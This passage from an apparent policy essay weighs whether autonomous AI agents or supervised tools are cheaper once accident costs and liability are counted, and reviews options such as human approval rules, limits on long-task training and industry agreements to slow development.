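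Accidents would change that choice only if they cost more than agents save. Suppose an agent does a job for $10, while a tool and a person to check its work cost $60. If a serious accident costs $1 million, the agent is cheaper as long as it has fewer than one accident in 20,000 jobs. If the company pays only a tenth of the damage and outsiders bear the rest, the agent remains cheaper for the company up to one accident in 2,000 jobs. Making developers liable for the whole cost would remove that difference. Liability would work less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for, which are the accidents safety researchers worry about most.

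Some customers may prefer less autonomous AI even if no new law requires it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, observes that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. A hospital or bank that has to answer for each decision may want a recommendation it can check. Such customers could support a sizeable market for tools, though other businesses could still use agents.

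A rule could instead require a person to approve certain actions, or restrict agents in certain fields. It would have to cover how models are deployed as well as the models companies sell, because anyone with an openly released predictor can add the loop. Qin and colleagues' base models solved over a third of their software problems with no further training. A limit on long-task reinforcement learning might be easier to enforce if only a few companies can afford the largest runs. It would also make the remaining agents less reliable, judging by how often the base models failed to recover from errors or finish their work.

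Developers could also agree among themselves to limit agents. A company that gives up agents alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all of them accept the same limits, none is at a disadvantage, and customers get slower or more expensive work. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, responded to METR's November report by pointing out that the labs could choose to stop, or others could stop them. Slowing all development is a different policy from favouring non-agents, though it would give tools and closely supervised systems more time to prove useful.

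The same report shows why an agreement may be hard to keep. If AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, pausing for six months gives up what used to be a year's improvement. A developer that suspects its rivals are continuing therefore has more to lose by stopping than before, and it may suspect this even if everyone is keeping the agreement. Outside inspectors could help, but they would need to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.
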